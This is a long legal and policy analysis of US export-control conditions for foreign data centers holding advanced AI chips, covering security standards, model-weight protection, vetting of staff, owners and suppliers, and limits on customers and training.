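Paragraph 15 begins with "Deploying AI Systems Securely", which the National Security Agency (NSA) issued in April 2024 with agencies from other English-speaking countries. This short document is for organizations that run AI systems developed by someone else. Its recommendations include limiting access, testing systems before and during use, keeping logs, and storing model weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network.

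BIS required compliance with "all best practices" in the document and with the recommended actions for every goal the NSA had cross-referenced from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's voluntary Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals. This turned advice into a condition of receiving chips. Advice can be general because readers will use their judgment, but a company whose VEU status depends on compliance has to decide what each general phrase requires it to do.

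The guidance also fits some VEUs better than others. A company that rents out bare machines does not deploy the AI systems its customers run on them and may know little about those systems. It could hardly test its customers' models, and most customers would object if it tried.

Operators also had to log usage, including the use of outside companies' software interfaces and of tools for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). This requirement is the most useful part of paragraph 15 for preventing diversion, because inspectors need such logs to detect remote access by barred customers. BIS did not specify how detailed the logs should be. Logging accounts, times and numbers of chips would help inspectors a great deal without revealing what customers were building.

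### Limits on access to model weights

The last part of paragraph 15 applied only to model weights that needed an export license under the diffusion framework. Outside the partner countries, only facilities that partner-country companies owned or operated could hold such weights, so these rules mattered mainly to Universal VEUs. The rules did not prevent a company from intentionally publishing its weights.

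The operator had to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, "directly or indirectly", it had to work out the output rate the interface needed to function, monitor the actual rate, and enforce a limit to keep output from exceeding the needed rate.

A stricter rule applied to interfaces whose permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. Each had to be a "narrow, well-defined API" (application programming interface), such as one for inference (running the model to get answers) or fine-tuning. An API accepts a fixed set of requests, unlike a connection that lets a user copy any file. The operator also had to review the API thoroughly and secure it against extraction attacks, in which someone reconstructs a model from its answers to many queries.

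The threshold is easy to calculate. Six months is about 182.5 days, or 15.8 million seconds. For weights that take up *S* bytes, the threshold rate is

*S* ÷ 15,800,000 bytes per second.

A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a trillion bytes, so its threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A model one-tenth that size would have a threshold of about 6 kilobytes per second. The table applies the test to the larger model and assumes that each token, the unit of text a model produces, takes up four bytes.

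| Interface | Output rate | Time to send a trillion bytes |
|---|---|---|
| One person receiving text at 50 tokens per second | 200 bytes/s | 158 years |
| About 317 such people at once | 63 kilobytes/s | 6 months |
| One person watching generated video at 5 megabits per second | 625 kilobytes/s | 18.5 days |
| 100,000 people receiving text at once | 20 megabytes/s | 14 hours |
| An engineer's file connection at 1 gigabit per second | 125 megabytes/s | 2.2 hours |
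| Loading the model onto a group of servers in one minute | 16.7 gigabytes/s | 1 minute |

A commercial chatbot with more than a few hundred simultaneous users would have exceeded the threshold. Its owner would have had to change little, since customers already reach a chatbot through a narrow interface that returns answers and does not let them copy files. The additional work would have been the review and protection against extraction attacks. For example, a provider might have had to stop returning detailed probabilities for each possible next word, because an attacker can learn more about the model from them than from the text alone.

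The rule would have had more effect inside the company. Researchers often work directly with weights to find faults or study how a model behaves, and someone could copy an entire model over a normal office network connection in an afternoon. Under paragraph 15, researchers would have had to use purpose-built tools that performed set tasks and never released the weights. This is inconvenient, but it addresses the most obvious risk, which is theft by a single employee or by someone with a stolen password.

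Loading a model onto servers is harder to fit into the rule, because it has to be fast and moves the actual weights at more than 250,000 times the threshold rate. BIS gave inference and fine-tuning only as examples, so a tightly controlled loading system could probably have counted as a narrow interface. But an operator would have wanted to confirm this before building a data center around it.

The six-month test also has two gaps. It applies to each interface separately, so an operator could have had 20 connections running at 50 kilobytes per second, each below the threshold, that together sent out the whole model in less than 12 days. A thief could also take a compressed copy. Compressing each parameter of this model from 8 bits to 4 halves its size, usually with some loss of quality, and the smaller copy would take about three months to send at 63 kilobytes per second. A limit on total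 output from the place where the weights are stored, based on the smallest useful copy, would have closed both gaps.

These rules protect the model, which is a separate controlled item from the chips. They do not keep chips or computing power from barred parties, so a data center could comply fully while renting its chips to them.

### Cost and feasibility

Guards are the easiest cost to estimate. A post staffed at all hours needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A site with three guarded entrances would need about 13 full-time guards, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with ten such sites would need about 130.

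Much of the security cost does not depend on how many chips a site holds, so it matters far more to small operators. If a chip costs $25,000, a security program costing $25 million a year would equal 1 percent of the chips' purchase price at a site with 100,000 chips and 50 percent at a site with 2,000. Smaller sites could spend less, but they would still need guards, an operations center and an annual assessment. Some could instead get chips through small orders under the separate exception, which did not require the buyer to follow Supplement 10.

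Few operators outside the United States are likely to have met the full standard when BIS published it. FedRAMP reported that 652 responded to its quarterly communications test in July 2026 and 10 failed, which suggests about 660 certified services at all levels, only some of them at High. This count covers cloud services rather than buildings, and one company can have many. Large American cloud companies had already taken some of their US services through High assessments, so they had the staff and paperwork, but they would still have had to bring their foreign sites up to the same level.

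An operator without that experience would have had more work to do. Many commercial data centers show customers a SOC 2 report, an auditor's examination of their security controls. FedRAMP accepts one type of SOC 2 report for entry to Class A, which is three classes below the class that replaces High. BIS gave companies eight more months to comply with these paragraphs than with most of the diffusion framework, which suggests that it knew they would need time.

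This gave American companies an advantage over local competitors, and a government such as India's could reasonably have seen the standard as a trade barrier presented as security. That advantage does not show that the standard was unnecessary, because a data center with 100,000 advanced chips is an attractive target for foreign intelligence services wherever its owner comes from. The objection is stronger against requirements such as backup power and water sensors, which raised costs for newcomers without protecting anything that BIS controls.

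FedRAMP officials have since criticized detailed requirements like those BIS adopted. FedRAMP concluded that its additional rules had encouraged companies and assessors to follow an older, government-specific approach that was often wrong for commercial cloud services and sometimes made them less secure. It removed its own instructions for carrying out the NIST controls but kept the controls themselves, so the criticism does not apply to the basic choice of NIST 800-53. BIS also has a good reason to set firmer requirements than FedRAMP does, at least for the controls that track hardware and who uses it. An agency that dislikes a cloud company's choices can move its data elsewhere, but BIS cannot easily recover chips once they are installed in a foreign data center.

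## Vetting of staff, owners and suppliers

A data center that meets every technical standard can still lose control of its chips if the people who run, own or supply it answer to a barred party. BIS addressed this risk in four paragraphs of Supplement 10. Paragraph 18 covers staff, paragraph 13 owners, paragraph 2 military and intelligence partners, and paragraph 3 investments, shareholders and suppliers.

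### Staff with access to the building

Under paragraph 18, a VEU needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center "or corresponding systems". BIS left most of the plan's content to the company and set specific tests only for people who could enter the data center without an escort.

| Person's background | Result under paragraph 18 |
|---|---|
| Named on a Treasury sanctions list | Exclusion |
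| Past job with the government, military or an intelligence service of a country of concern | Exclusion |
| Past job with a party on the Entity List or a Treasury sanctions list | Exclusion |
| Past job with any other company headquartered in a country of concern | Extra vetting of continuing ties and obligations |
| Citizen of a country of concern with none of these jobs | No special test |

The tests depend on past employers. A Chinese citizen who has only ever worked for Microsoft in Singapore could enter freely, but an American who once worked for Huawei could not, because Huawei is on the Entity List. Past employment is a better guide than citizenship to whom someone might still feel obliged to help.

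But BIS set no time limit or minimum rank for the exclusion. Read literally, it covers an engineer who spent one summer at Huawei in 2012, seven years before BIS listed the company. It also reaches well beyond China. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists Lebanon, Iraq, Sudan and Cyprus among the countries of concern. Gulf employers recruit many engineers from Lebanon and Sudan, and some of them will have worked for a ministry at home. Cyprus, an EU member, drafts its young men into the army. BIS did not say whether military service counts as employment. If it does, most Cypriot men would have needed an escort.

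The exclusion also does not cover people who never enter the building. A system administrator who works from home and can create customer accounts needs no escort, so only the company's own vetting plan applies. That administrator could do far more than a cleaner to give a barred party remote access.

Companies would also have struggled to verify what people told them. A government agency investigates Americans who need access to classified information and decides whether to grant it. A Malaysian data center would have had to rely on résumés, references and commercial background checks. Anyone whom Chinese intelligence had placed there would presumably have a clean résumé, so the exclusion mostly catches people who answer honestly.

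Many of the people involved would not have been the VEU's employees. A VEU that rented space would have needed contracts allowing it to vet the landlord's electricians and the security company's guards. BIS (2025) also applied both paragraph 18 and the technical standards to some facilities outside the VEU program that stored controlled model weights.

### Insider threats

Paragraph 18 also required a program to detect, assess and manage insider threats, following a guide that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had written as voluntary advice. BIS told VEUs to pay particular attention to insiders who could enable access or prohibited uses. Such an insider might be a sales manager who takes a bribe to approve a shell company's account, or a technician who records working servers as scrap and sells them.

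The insider-threat requirement addresses diversion more directly than the employment tests do. It covers what people do after they are hired, wherever they used to work, and it can include the administrator at home. But it works only if management wants to stop diversion, because an owner who is secretly selling computing time to a Chinese customer will not report it.

### Conflicts with local law

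BIS included no exception for checks that local law forbids. A VEU in Poland, for instance, would have had to follow EU data-protection law, which limits what employers may collect about their staff and when they may send it abroad. Paragraph 11 required VEUs to keep compliance records, which would include the vetting files, for five years and give them to BIS on request.

Excluding former employees of the Chinese government could also breach discrimination law, because it affects Chinese people far more than others even though the test does not mention nationality. Many legal systems, including the EU's, can treat a neutral rule with that effect as discrimination unless the employer shows that it is necessary for a legitimate purpose. A court might accept protection against espionage as a legitimate purpose but doubt that it is necessary to exclude someone over one summer job 13 years ago.

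Both objections have good replies. The United States is not alone in calling for staff vetting. NPSA, the British government's protective-security authority, names inadequate pre-employment screening as a weakness that makes data centers more vulnerable to insiders. Paragraph 18 governs unescorted access and does not require dismissal, so an employer could provide an escort or move the person to other work. These replies justify screening in general better than they justify an exclusion with no time limit.

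Federal regulations require defense contractors to train their insider-threat staff in the applicable privacy and civil-liberties policies. BIS did not include this safeguard in paragraph 18, although it borrowed its ownership test from the same set of regulations.

Administration officials have since floated barring foreign employees of US AI labs from the most advanced models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Such a ban would depend on citizenship, so it would exclude many people whom paragraph 18 would admit.

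### The ownership test

The test in paragraph 13 is for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which the US government assesses when deciding whether a company can be trusted with classified information. Under 32 CFR 117.11, a US company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Influence depends on more than the size of a shareholding. A shareholder with 8 percent and the right to appoint the finance director may have more influence than one with 30 percent and no say in management.

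Officials weigh eight factors together:

1. any record of espionage against US targets;
2. any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without permission;
3. its record of complying with US laws and contracts;
4. the sensitivity of the information it would handle;
5. the source and extent of the foreign interest, traced up through every parent company;
6. security agreements between the governments involved;
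7. ownership or control by a foreign government;
8. anything else that shows an ability to control or influence the company.

BIS narrowed the test to influence from countries of concern, so an Emirati operator could belong to the Emirati government. It also extended the test to all of a VEU's parents and subsidiaries and added five factors, three of which largely repeat items 2, 6 and 8. One of the two new factors was the company's financial viability, which matters because a company short of cash may accept money from anyone. The other was counterintelligence concerns about its owners and senior managers, including their ties to nationals of countries of concern. A director's Chinese relatives or business partners could therefore count against the company, even though the tests for staff did not consider nationality.

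Finding foreign influence over a US contractor usually starts a negotiation over remedies, and the outcome depends on how much power the foreign owner has. BIS did not adopt those remedies for validated end users.

| Foreign owner's position | Remedy available to a US contractor |
|---|---|
| No right to a board seat | Board resolution certifying that the owner will not have access to classified information |
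| Board seat, but no control | Security control agreement, with at least one security-cleared US citizen as an outside director |
| Effective control | Special security agreement, which leaves the owner a minority voice on the board |
| Effective control, with the owner fully separated from management | Voting trust or proxy agreement, which gives the owner's votes to cleared US citizens |

Paragraph 13 required a VEU to ensure that there were "no" foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) factors related to countries of concern. Read literally, this would have disqualified an applicant with any Chinese influence. But paragraph 3 required VEUs to report Chinese shareholdings, which would make little sense if every holding were forbidden. BIS probably meant to weigh the factors together, as the contractor rules do, and accept some remedies. An applicant could not have known which remedies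 BIS would accept, and a Malaysian company could hardly have used the contractor remedy of appointing security-cleared Americans to its board.

The test is demanding compared with other US ownership rules. BIS's affiliates rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least 50 percent of, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) put it on hold until January 10, 2027. The Defense Department has also proposed applying FOCI requirements beyond chips, to most unclassified contracts above $5 million, with an exception for commercial products and services, according to DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026).

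### Reporting shareholders and lenders

Paragraph 3 required a VEU to report every ownership stake held by a restricted party or by an entity headquartered in a country of concern. This included contingent interests, such as a loan the lender can convert into shares, and debts from similar arrangements. BIS did not set a percentage above which a stake was forbidden.

BIS exempted investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, and counted affiliated investors together. It also counted all the bodies that a single country's national and local governments control as one investor, so ten Chinese state funds could not each hold $900,000 unnoticed. For a company worth *V*, the limit is

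the smaller of 0.01 × *V* and $1,000,000.

The two limits are equal when *V* is $100 million. Above that value, only the dollar limit matters. For a company worth $10 billion, it exempts stakes of up to 0.01 percent. At $25,000 a chip, $100 million buys 4,000 chips, so nearly every company building at scale would have faced the dollar limit.

Only companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a partner country could use the exemption. A private company, or one listed in Kuala Lumpur, Singapore, Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, would have had to report even a single share held by a Chinese fund. Listed companies often see only the name of the bank holding shares for a client, so they could not have been sure their reports were complete.

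Officials can use these reports to detect a barred party gaining influence over a data center before that party gains access to the chips. A report of a 10 percent stake is useful for this, but it is hard to see what officials would have done with a report of a single share.

### Military partners and outbound investment

Paragraph 2 required a VEU, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff in their professional capacities to have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users. Ties included joint activities and research and development agreements. BIS relied on definitions elsewhere in the EAR, where "military end user" covers armed services, national police and organizations that support them, without naming countries. BIS presumably meant only end users in the countries to which the surrounding restrictions apply, which include China. Otherwise the rule would bar any company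 with a Pentagon contract, including the large American cloud companies most likely to seek Universal status.

A ban on ties to the Chinese military addresses diversion fairly directly, because a research partner is a likely route to computing power. The next requirement, in paragraph 3, has much less to do with the chips. It made VEUs follow the US outbound investment rules, which restrict Americans' investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the rules prohibit some transactions and require notice of others. The rules cover purchases of shares, certain loans, joint ventures and new facilities. They do not cover ordinary contracts for consulting, licensing or procurement, and they exempt investments in publicly traded securities.

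These rules normally bind "U.S. persons", and having an American subsidiary does not by itself make a foreign company one. BIS applied them to every VEU, American or not, and to its parents, subsidiaries and staff. Non-US companies were to send their notices to BIS with their VEU applications, but BIS did not explain what they should do about later investments.

BIS also barred VEUs from using an exemption that lets Treasury excuse transactions involving a country with adequate investment controls of its own. The Treasury Department's *Factors Related to a Designation Under 31 CFR § 850.501(g)* (2025) sets out how Treasury would choose such countries. The bar would have applied even if Treasury had judged the controls of a VEU's home country adequate.

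Suppose a Gulf sovereign wealth fund owned a data-center operator and also wanted to invest in a private chip designer in Shanghai. If the investment was of a prohibited type, the fund would have had to give it up or risk the operator's VEU status, even though the investment would not have moved any American chips. The requirement keeps foreign money from Chinese competitors, which may be a sensible aim, but as an operating condition it restricts parts of the owner's business that have nothing to do with the data center.

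The obligation may also have broadened without any change to Supplement 10. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* reports that Congress has added Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the countries covered and given Treasury until March 13, 2027 to write new regulations.

### Chinese equipment

Paragraph 3 also required a VEU to show that it had eliminated its dependence on certain suppliers:

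- advanced AI chips from companies headquartered in countries of concern, such as Huawei's Ascend processors;
- advanced networking equipment from such companies, including fast links between computers, telecommunications equipment and devices with strong encryption;
- equipment and services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks, which includes Huawei and ZTE network equipment and some Hikvision and Dahua cameras.

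VEUs also had to follow any bans that the Commerce Department issued under a separate program on foreign technology, such as its 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software.

This was narrower than the disclosure BIS had introduced in October 2024, which covered Chinese-made equipment of every kind. Paragraph 3 did not cover Chinese cooling pumps, for example. It was also stricter, because a plan was no longer enough. BIS accepted a "credible plan" for meeting security standards, but not for meeting the supplier requirement. BIS did not define "dependencies", so it is unclear whether a company could keep a few Huawei switches that it could easily do without.

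There is a reasonable case for excluding Chinese network equipment, because manufacturers often have remote access for maintenance and a switch carries the traffic of everyone using the chips. The ban on Chinese AI chips is harder to justify on these grounds, since having an Ascend processor in the same data center does not help anyone obtain an Nvidia one. Gibson Dunn wrote that the security requirements encouraged countries outside the partner group to align technologically with the United States. That explains the chip ban better than preventing diversion does.

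### A Malaysian operator with Chinese ties

Companies with Chinese connections were common in the places where BIS expected new data centers. DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* describes Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba investing in Malaysia alongside Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. As a hypothetical example, a private Malaysian operator applies for National VEU status in early 2025. A Chinese investment company owns 12 percent of the operator, holds one of its eight board seats and has lent it $30 million in debt convertible into shares. The operator uses Huawei switches to connect its servers and Hikvision cameras to monitor its doors. Four engineers used to work for a Chinese cloud company that is not on any US blacklist, and two used to work for Huawei.

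| Existing arrangement | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 12 percent stake and convertible loan | Report both, and show that they give no Chinese party influence |
| Chinese director | Probably remove, or strictly limit the director's role |
| Huawei switches and Hikvision cameras | Replace before approval |
| Four engineers from the unlisted cloud company | Vet their continuing ties, then decide |
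| Two engineers from Huawei | Stop unescorted access |

The shareholder is the hardest part, because BIS gave no figure for an acceptable stake. A director can normally see customer lists and vote on who runs the company, so the investor's board seat is a bigger problem than its 12 percent stake. The operator could ask the investor to give up the seat, refinance the loan with a Malaysian bank, and pass a board resolution barring the investor from the site and from customer records. Under the contractor rules, a resolution may be enough for a shareholder without a board seat. BIS encouraged applicants to submit drafts, so the operator could find out whether officials would accept this arrangement before paying for anything else. If they would not, the investor would have to sell its stake.

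Replacing the switches would be expensive but simple. The operator could keep Chinese generators and pumps under paragraph 3, but it would still have to describe its plans for Chinese-made equipment in its application.

For the four engineers, the extra vetting would cover anything that might still tie them to their old employer, such as unvested shares, a promise of a job or a debt. If nothing turned up, they could work as before. The two from Huawei could enter only with an escort. Escorting an engineer who spends 40 hours a week among the servers would take 40 hours of someone else's time, so the operator would probably move them to other work. It could let them administer the servers remotely without breaking the explicit exclusion, although remote access would give them more opportunity to help a barred party than walking around the building would.

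Nobody outside the company would regularly check most of this, because the annual attestation covered only the NIST controls. In later Gulf projects, outside firms have taken on a larger role. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm is the Commerce-approved security consultant for an AI chip installation at KAUST, a Saudi university, and recommends making such oversight a standard part of AI exports. The firm would profit if that recommendation were adopted, but an independent reviewer could at least have checked whether the Malaysian operator's investor had stopped receiving customer records.

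The operator could also choose not to apply for validated end-user status and keep its investor and switches. Its suppliers would then need ordinary licenses, which counted against Malaysia's national allocation but did not automatically require compliance with Supplement 10.

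## Limits on customers and uses

Most people who use a data center's chips are customers who log in over a network. When BIS wrote Supplement 10, it had held for 16 years that serving these customers was not an export. Paragraphs 4, 7, 8 and 9 of the supplement covered what VEUs could do with chips, models and customers.

### Renting out computing power

In October 2008, a company asked whether the EAR covered grid and cloud computing, in which customers run work on a provider's machines over the internet. BIS (2009) answered that the EAR did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It was also not normally the exporter when a foreign customer took the results abroad.

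BIS still treated sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer as an export. It also still required Americans to get a license for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge included awareness that such assistance was highly probable, but the company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers ran, so it would rarely have known.

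BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it, and found no basis for requiring a license even when the user was a foreign government. The lawyer DeButts (2014) concluded that providers could sell computing and storage across borders without export authorization.

Those opinions had large consequences once advanced AI chips needed licenses. Until November 2026, export controls did not stop data centers from selling remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be exported without a license, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

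BIS could still attach conditions to the delivery of the chips. It had said in 2009 that if a license limited who could use an exported computer, the limit still applied when the owner used the computer to provide a service outside the EAR. BIS then waived one such limit for clouds that pool many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. BIS mostly avoided that problem in Supplement 10 by placing conditions on the whole company instead of on particular machines.

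### Who could receive chips

Under paragraph 4, a VEU needed BIS's permission to transfer advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to:

- any entity located or headquartered in a country of concern;
- anyone working for a party on the Entity List, the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions lists or the Treasury's main sanctions list;
- anyone employed by the government of a country of concern, or who presented a high risk of helping to divert chips to one.

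Paragraph 4 is a condition against diversion, but it added little. VEUs already needed separate authorization to move chips anywhere other than their own approved sites, and BIS stated that the paragraph did not permit any transfer that otherwise needed a license. Its main effect was to make a prohibited transfer a breach of the VEU conditions as well as of the general rules.

Paragraph 4 also did little to limit remote access, because it covered transfers of hardware. BIS has taken the view since 2009 that a customer who rents a chip receives a service and no hardware.

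Paragraph 4 mentions only companies headquartered in a country of concern, whereas most of BIS's other chip rules also cover companies "whose ultimate parent" is headquartered there. A Chinese company's subsidiary with its own head office in Singapore therefore falls outside the paragraph's wording. The general license requirement still covered that subsidiary, so the omission mattered little for hardware. It mattered more in paragraph 7, which has the same omission.

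### Training the largest models

Paragraph 7 restricted the training of controlled models, meaning closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A VEU needed BIS's approval to train such a model outside the partner countries (which here include the United States), or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside them.

| Location of the data center | Customer headquartered in a partner country | Customer headquartered elsewhere |
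|---|---|---|
| Partner country | Allowed | BIS approval needed |
| Anywhere else | BIS approval needed | BIS approval needed |

The phrase "in whole or in part" extended the rule to a customer that did a third of its training in Malaysia and the rest in Japan.

BIS explained how to count operations, using one simple layer of a neural network as an example. If the layer has *N* parameters, each item of training data takes about 2*N* operations to pass forward through it and 4*N* to pass back and adjust the parameters. Training on *D* items therefore takes

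6 × *N* × *D* operations.

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 50,000 H100s, roughly the default allocation for a country, would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

BIS set the quotas for National VEUs by estimating the cluster needed to train the most advanced models and allowing clusters about 12 months behind. Yet under paragraph 7, a National VEU in India could not use its quota to train a controlled model, even its own, without further approval. An Indian company that bought chips under an ordinary license did not face this restriction unless BIS wrote a similar condition into the license. Without such a condition, the National VEU had less freedom to train, even though it had accepted stricter security rules.

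The rule also applied to a VEU's parents and subsidiaries, and its ban on renting to foreign developers had no geographic limit. Read literally, the rule barred a US company with Universal VEU status from training a controlled model for an Indian customer, even at a data center in Virginia. A US cloud company without VEU status could do this work, although BIS added guidance warning that it created a substantial risk of an illegal export. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, seek a license or tell the customer to seek one.

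The half of paragraph 7 that restricted where frontier training could happen was an operating condition. It served the stated aim of keeping leading AI development in the United States and allied countries, whoever the customer was, and it barred an American laboratory from training in a fully compliant data center in Poland. There is a reasonable security case for restricting location, because weights are created where training takes place and a thief needs to copy them only once, but Supplement 10 already had rules for protecting weights.

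### Inference and fine-tuning

Paragraph 7 allowed VEUs to provide access to AI models through an API and to rent out computing power for inference. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these activities only if it placed "equivalent restrictions" on computing resources in the United States. Without such restrictions, a ban on inference abroad would have sent the same customers to clouds in the United States.

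Second, a VEU could fine-tune a controlled model if the additional training used no more than 25 percent of the operations that went into the original. For an original model trained with *T* operations, the limit is

0.25 × *T*.

If *T* is 4 × 10^26, the allowance is 10^26, which is also the threshold BIS set for a controlled model. A company could therefore do a great deal of new training on a large enough model and still call it fine-tuning. BIS did not say whether successive rounds of fine-tuning counted toward a single allowance, so two customers might each have claimed a full allowance on the same model.

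Models built on published weights stayed outside the controls unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model. BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the regulation's figure is binding.

### Storing and publishing model weights

Under paragraph 8, a VEU could store controlled weights, or send them to be stored, in any partner country. In other countries, except countries of concern, it could use only facilities that a partner-country company owned or operated and that met the standards for site security, AI cybersecurity and personnel.

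This excluded a National VEU from Malaysia that ran its own data center, however well it protected the building. The words "owned or operated" let it get around this by hiring an American or Japanese company as operator. It could also run open models, or pass its customers' requests to a model stored elsewhere. But it could not host a controlled model itself, so the permission to rent out chips for inference was worth less to it than to a nearby American competitor.

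Paragraph 8's requirement for secure facilities is a reasonable safeguard against theft. The nationality test is less precise. BIS may have included it in the belief that US and allied courts can reach companies based in their own territory, but it did not explain why the ownership test, inspections and site standards were insufficient.

At the end of Supplement 10, BIS exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from all of the supplement's provisions. A developer that could not lawfully send its weights to a Malaysian-run data center could therefore post them online, where that data center could download them. BIS judged that the benefits of open weights, which let small companies build products and outside researchers study risks, outweighed the dangers for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

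The exemption covered publishing a model but probably not training it. A foreign company that promised to release its model later would still have needed approval under paragraph 7, because the weights would be unpublished during training.

### Military customers and human rights

Paragraph 9 made VEUs responsible for ensuring that nothing subject to the EAR was used to support three kinds of activity. This requirement covered ordinary servers and software as well as advanced AI chips.

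Paragraph 9 prohibited anything described in Part 744 of the EAR, which had been off limits to Data Center VEUs since 2024. It also prohibited support for military and intelligence bodies based in countries of concern, and for such bodies elsewhere if BIS told the VEU that they posed an unacceptable risk. These two clauses address diversion directly, and they apply to computing power as well as hardware because they cover the use of the items. Inference for a Chinese military laboratory would have broken paragraph 9 even though paragraph 7 did not restrict inference.

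The third kind was any activity that enabled human-rights abuses or the repression of democracy, with censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive genetic collection as examples. This limit applied to every customer in every country. A VEU also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so.

BIS did not say whose law determines whether surveillance is unlawful. For example, a police ministry might rent chips to match faces from street cameras. The operator may see only a stream of images, which could come from a search for missing children or for protesters. If the ministry has the legal power to do both, the operator has to decide whether its own government is repressive and perhaps refuse to serve it.

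The human-rights clause has a serious purpose, because BIS first controlled these chips partly over their use in mass surveillance, and the company that rents them out may be the only outsider in a position to object. But an operator can follow a list of named agencies far more reliably than a general duty. BIS had given itself the power to name military and intelligence bodies, and extending that power to police forces and censors would have made the human-rights clause easier to obey and enforce.

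### Four customers of one cloud operator

Suppose an American cloud company has Universal VEU status and a data center in Malaysia that meets the security standards. Four customers approach the company.

| Customer | Request | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | Answer customers' questions with a controlled model | Paragraph 7 on inference, paragraph 8 on storage | Allowed |
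| Malaysian research lab | Fine-tune a controlled model on Malay legal texts | Paragraph 7, 25 percent limit | Allowed within the limit |
| Indian AI company | Train a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Paragraph 7 | BIS approval needed |
| Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese retailer | Rent chips for product recommendations, then buy some used servers | No express ban on the rental; general license requirement for the servers | Rental allowed, purchase very likely refused |

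The bank's case is simple because the bank never receives the model weights. To hold them on its own servers, it would need a license, and BIS would presume denial because the bank is headquartered outside the partner countries.

The lab needs some arithmetic. Assume that the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations, so the limit is 5 × 10^25. The model has a trillion parameters and uses all of them on every token. If the lab trains on 20 billion tokens three times over, it needs about

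6 × 10^12 × 60 × 10^9 = 3.6 × 10^23 operations.

That is 0.18 percent of the original training. The lab could process more than 8 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, so few customers would come close. The harder restriction is on the tuned model, which is still controlled. The lab could not take the weights away without a license and would have to keep using them through the operator's interface, under the limits on extracting weights.

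The Indian company fails both the location and headquarters tests in paragraph 7. Moving the work to the operator's site in Japan would solve only the location problem. A French company with the same request could use the Japanese site.

The Chinese retailer's subsidiary does no military or intelligence work, and its recommendation model needs far fewer than 10^26 operations, so nothing in Supplement 10 expressly stops the operator from renting it thousands of chips. BIS had suggested in October 2024 that approval letters might cap computing power for such customers at "prohibited thresholds", but it put no general cap in Supplement 10. It could have added one for a National VEU, but it had promised not to ask more of Universal applicants. BIS imposed a license requirement for data centers serving such customers in volume only in the November 2026 rule.

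Paragraph 7 would prevent the subsidiary from training a controlled model, because the data center is in Malaysia and Singapore is not a partner country. If both the subsidiary's headquarters and the training were in Tokyo, the literal wording would allow the training, because paragraph 7 depends on where the customer is headquartered and does not mention its parent. BIS almost certainly did not intend this. When companies in partner countries bought chips without a license, they had to certify that they would not rent them out for such training to customers with parents outside those countries.

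If the retailer were on the Entity List, the operator would have to consider paragraph 9, which covers the activities described in Part 744. That part includes rules on dealings with listed parties, but they mostly concern shipments. BIS did not explain whether these rules also covered renting out chips, so a careful operator would have refused to rent to the retailer.

### Screening customers

To comply with these paragraphs, an operator needed to know who each customer was, where its head office was, what it was doing and how much computing it had used. Paragraph 11 also required VEUs to carry out continuing "end user due diligence", but BIS did not list the required checks. These requirements were a sharp change from 2009, when BIS told providers that they did not need to ask about nationality.

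An operator can check the 10^26-operation threshold without looking at a customer's data, because chips have a maximum speed. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it would need about 1.17 million days to perform 10^26. A customer renting fewer than about 3,200 H100s for a year could not have trained a controlled model on them. That figure falls to about 1,600 if the customer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. The operator could therefore question only its few large customers.

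The fine-tuning limit is harder to check, because the operator needs to know how many operations were used to train the original model. Developers often keep that number secret, so the operator would have had to rely on the developer's word.

Hidden ownership of customers is a much bigger weakness. BIS applied a detailed ownership test to the VEU but none to its customers. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips, and renting chips through a subsidiary takes less effort. An operator could require customers to name their real owners and refuse those that would not, but Supplement 10 did not expressly require this. BIS also asked only National VEUs to list their customers, so officials would not routinely have seen the names of customers at an American company's sites abroad.

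Even a good customer check cannot identify the end users when the customer resells access. Suppose a genuine Indonesian cloud company rents 4,000 chips and sells time on them to 60 customers. The operator has one account, one contract and one set of logs, and cannot attribute the work to anyone but the reseller. The operator could require the reseller to screen its customers and share its records, or ban resale. BIS required neither, although paragraph 9 still held the operator responsible for some of what such customers did.

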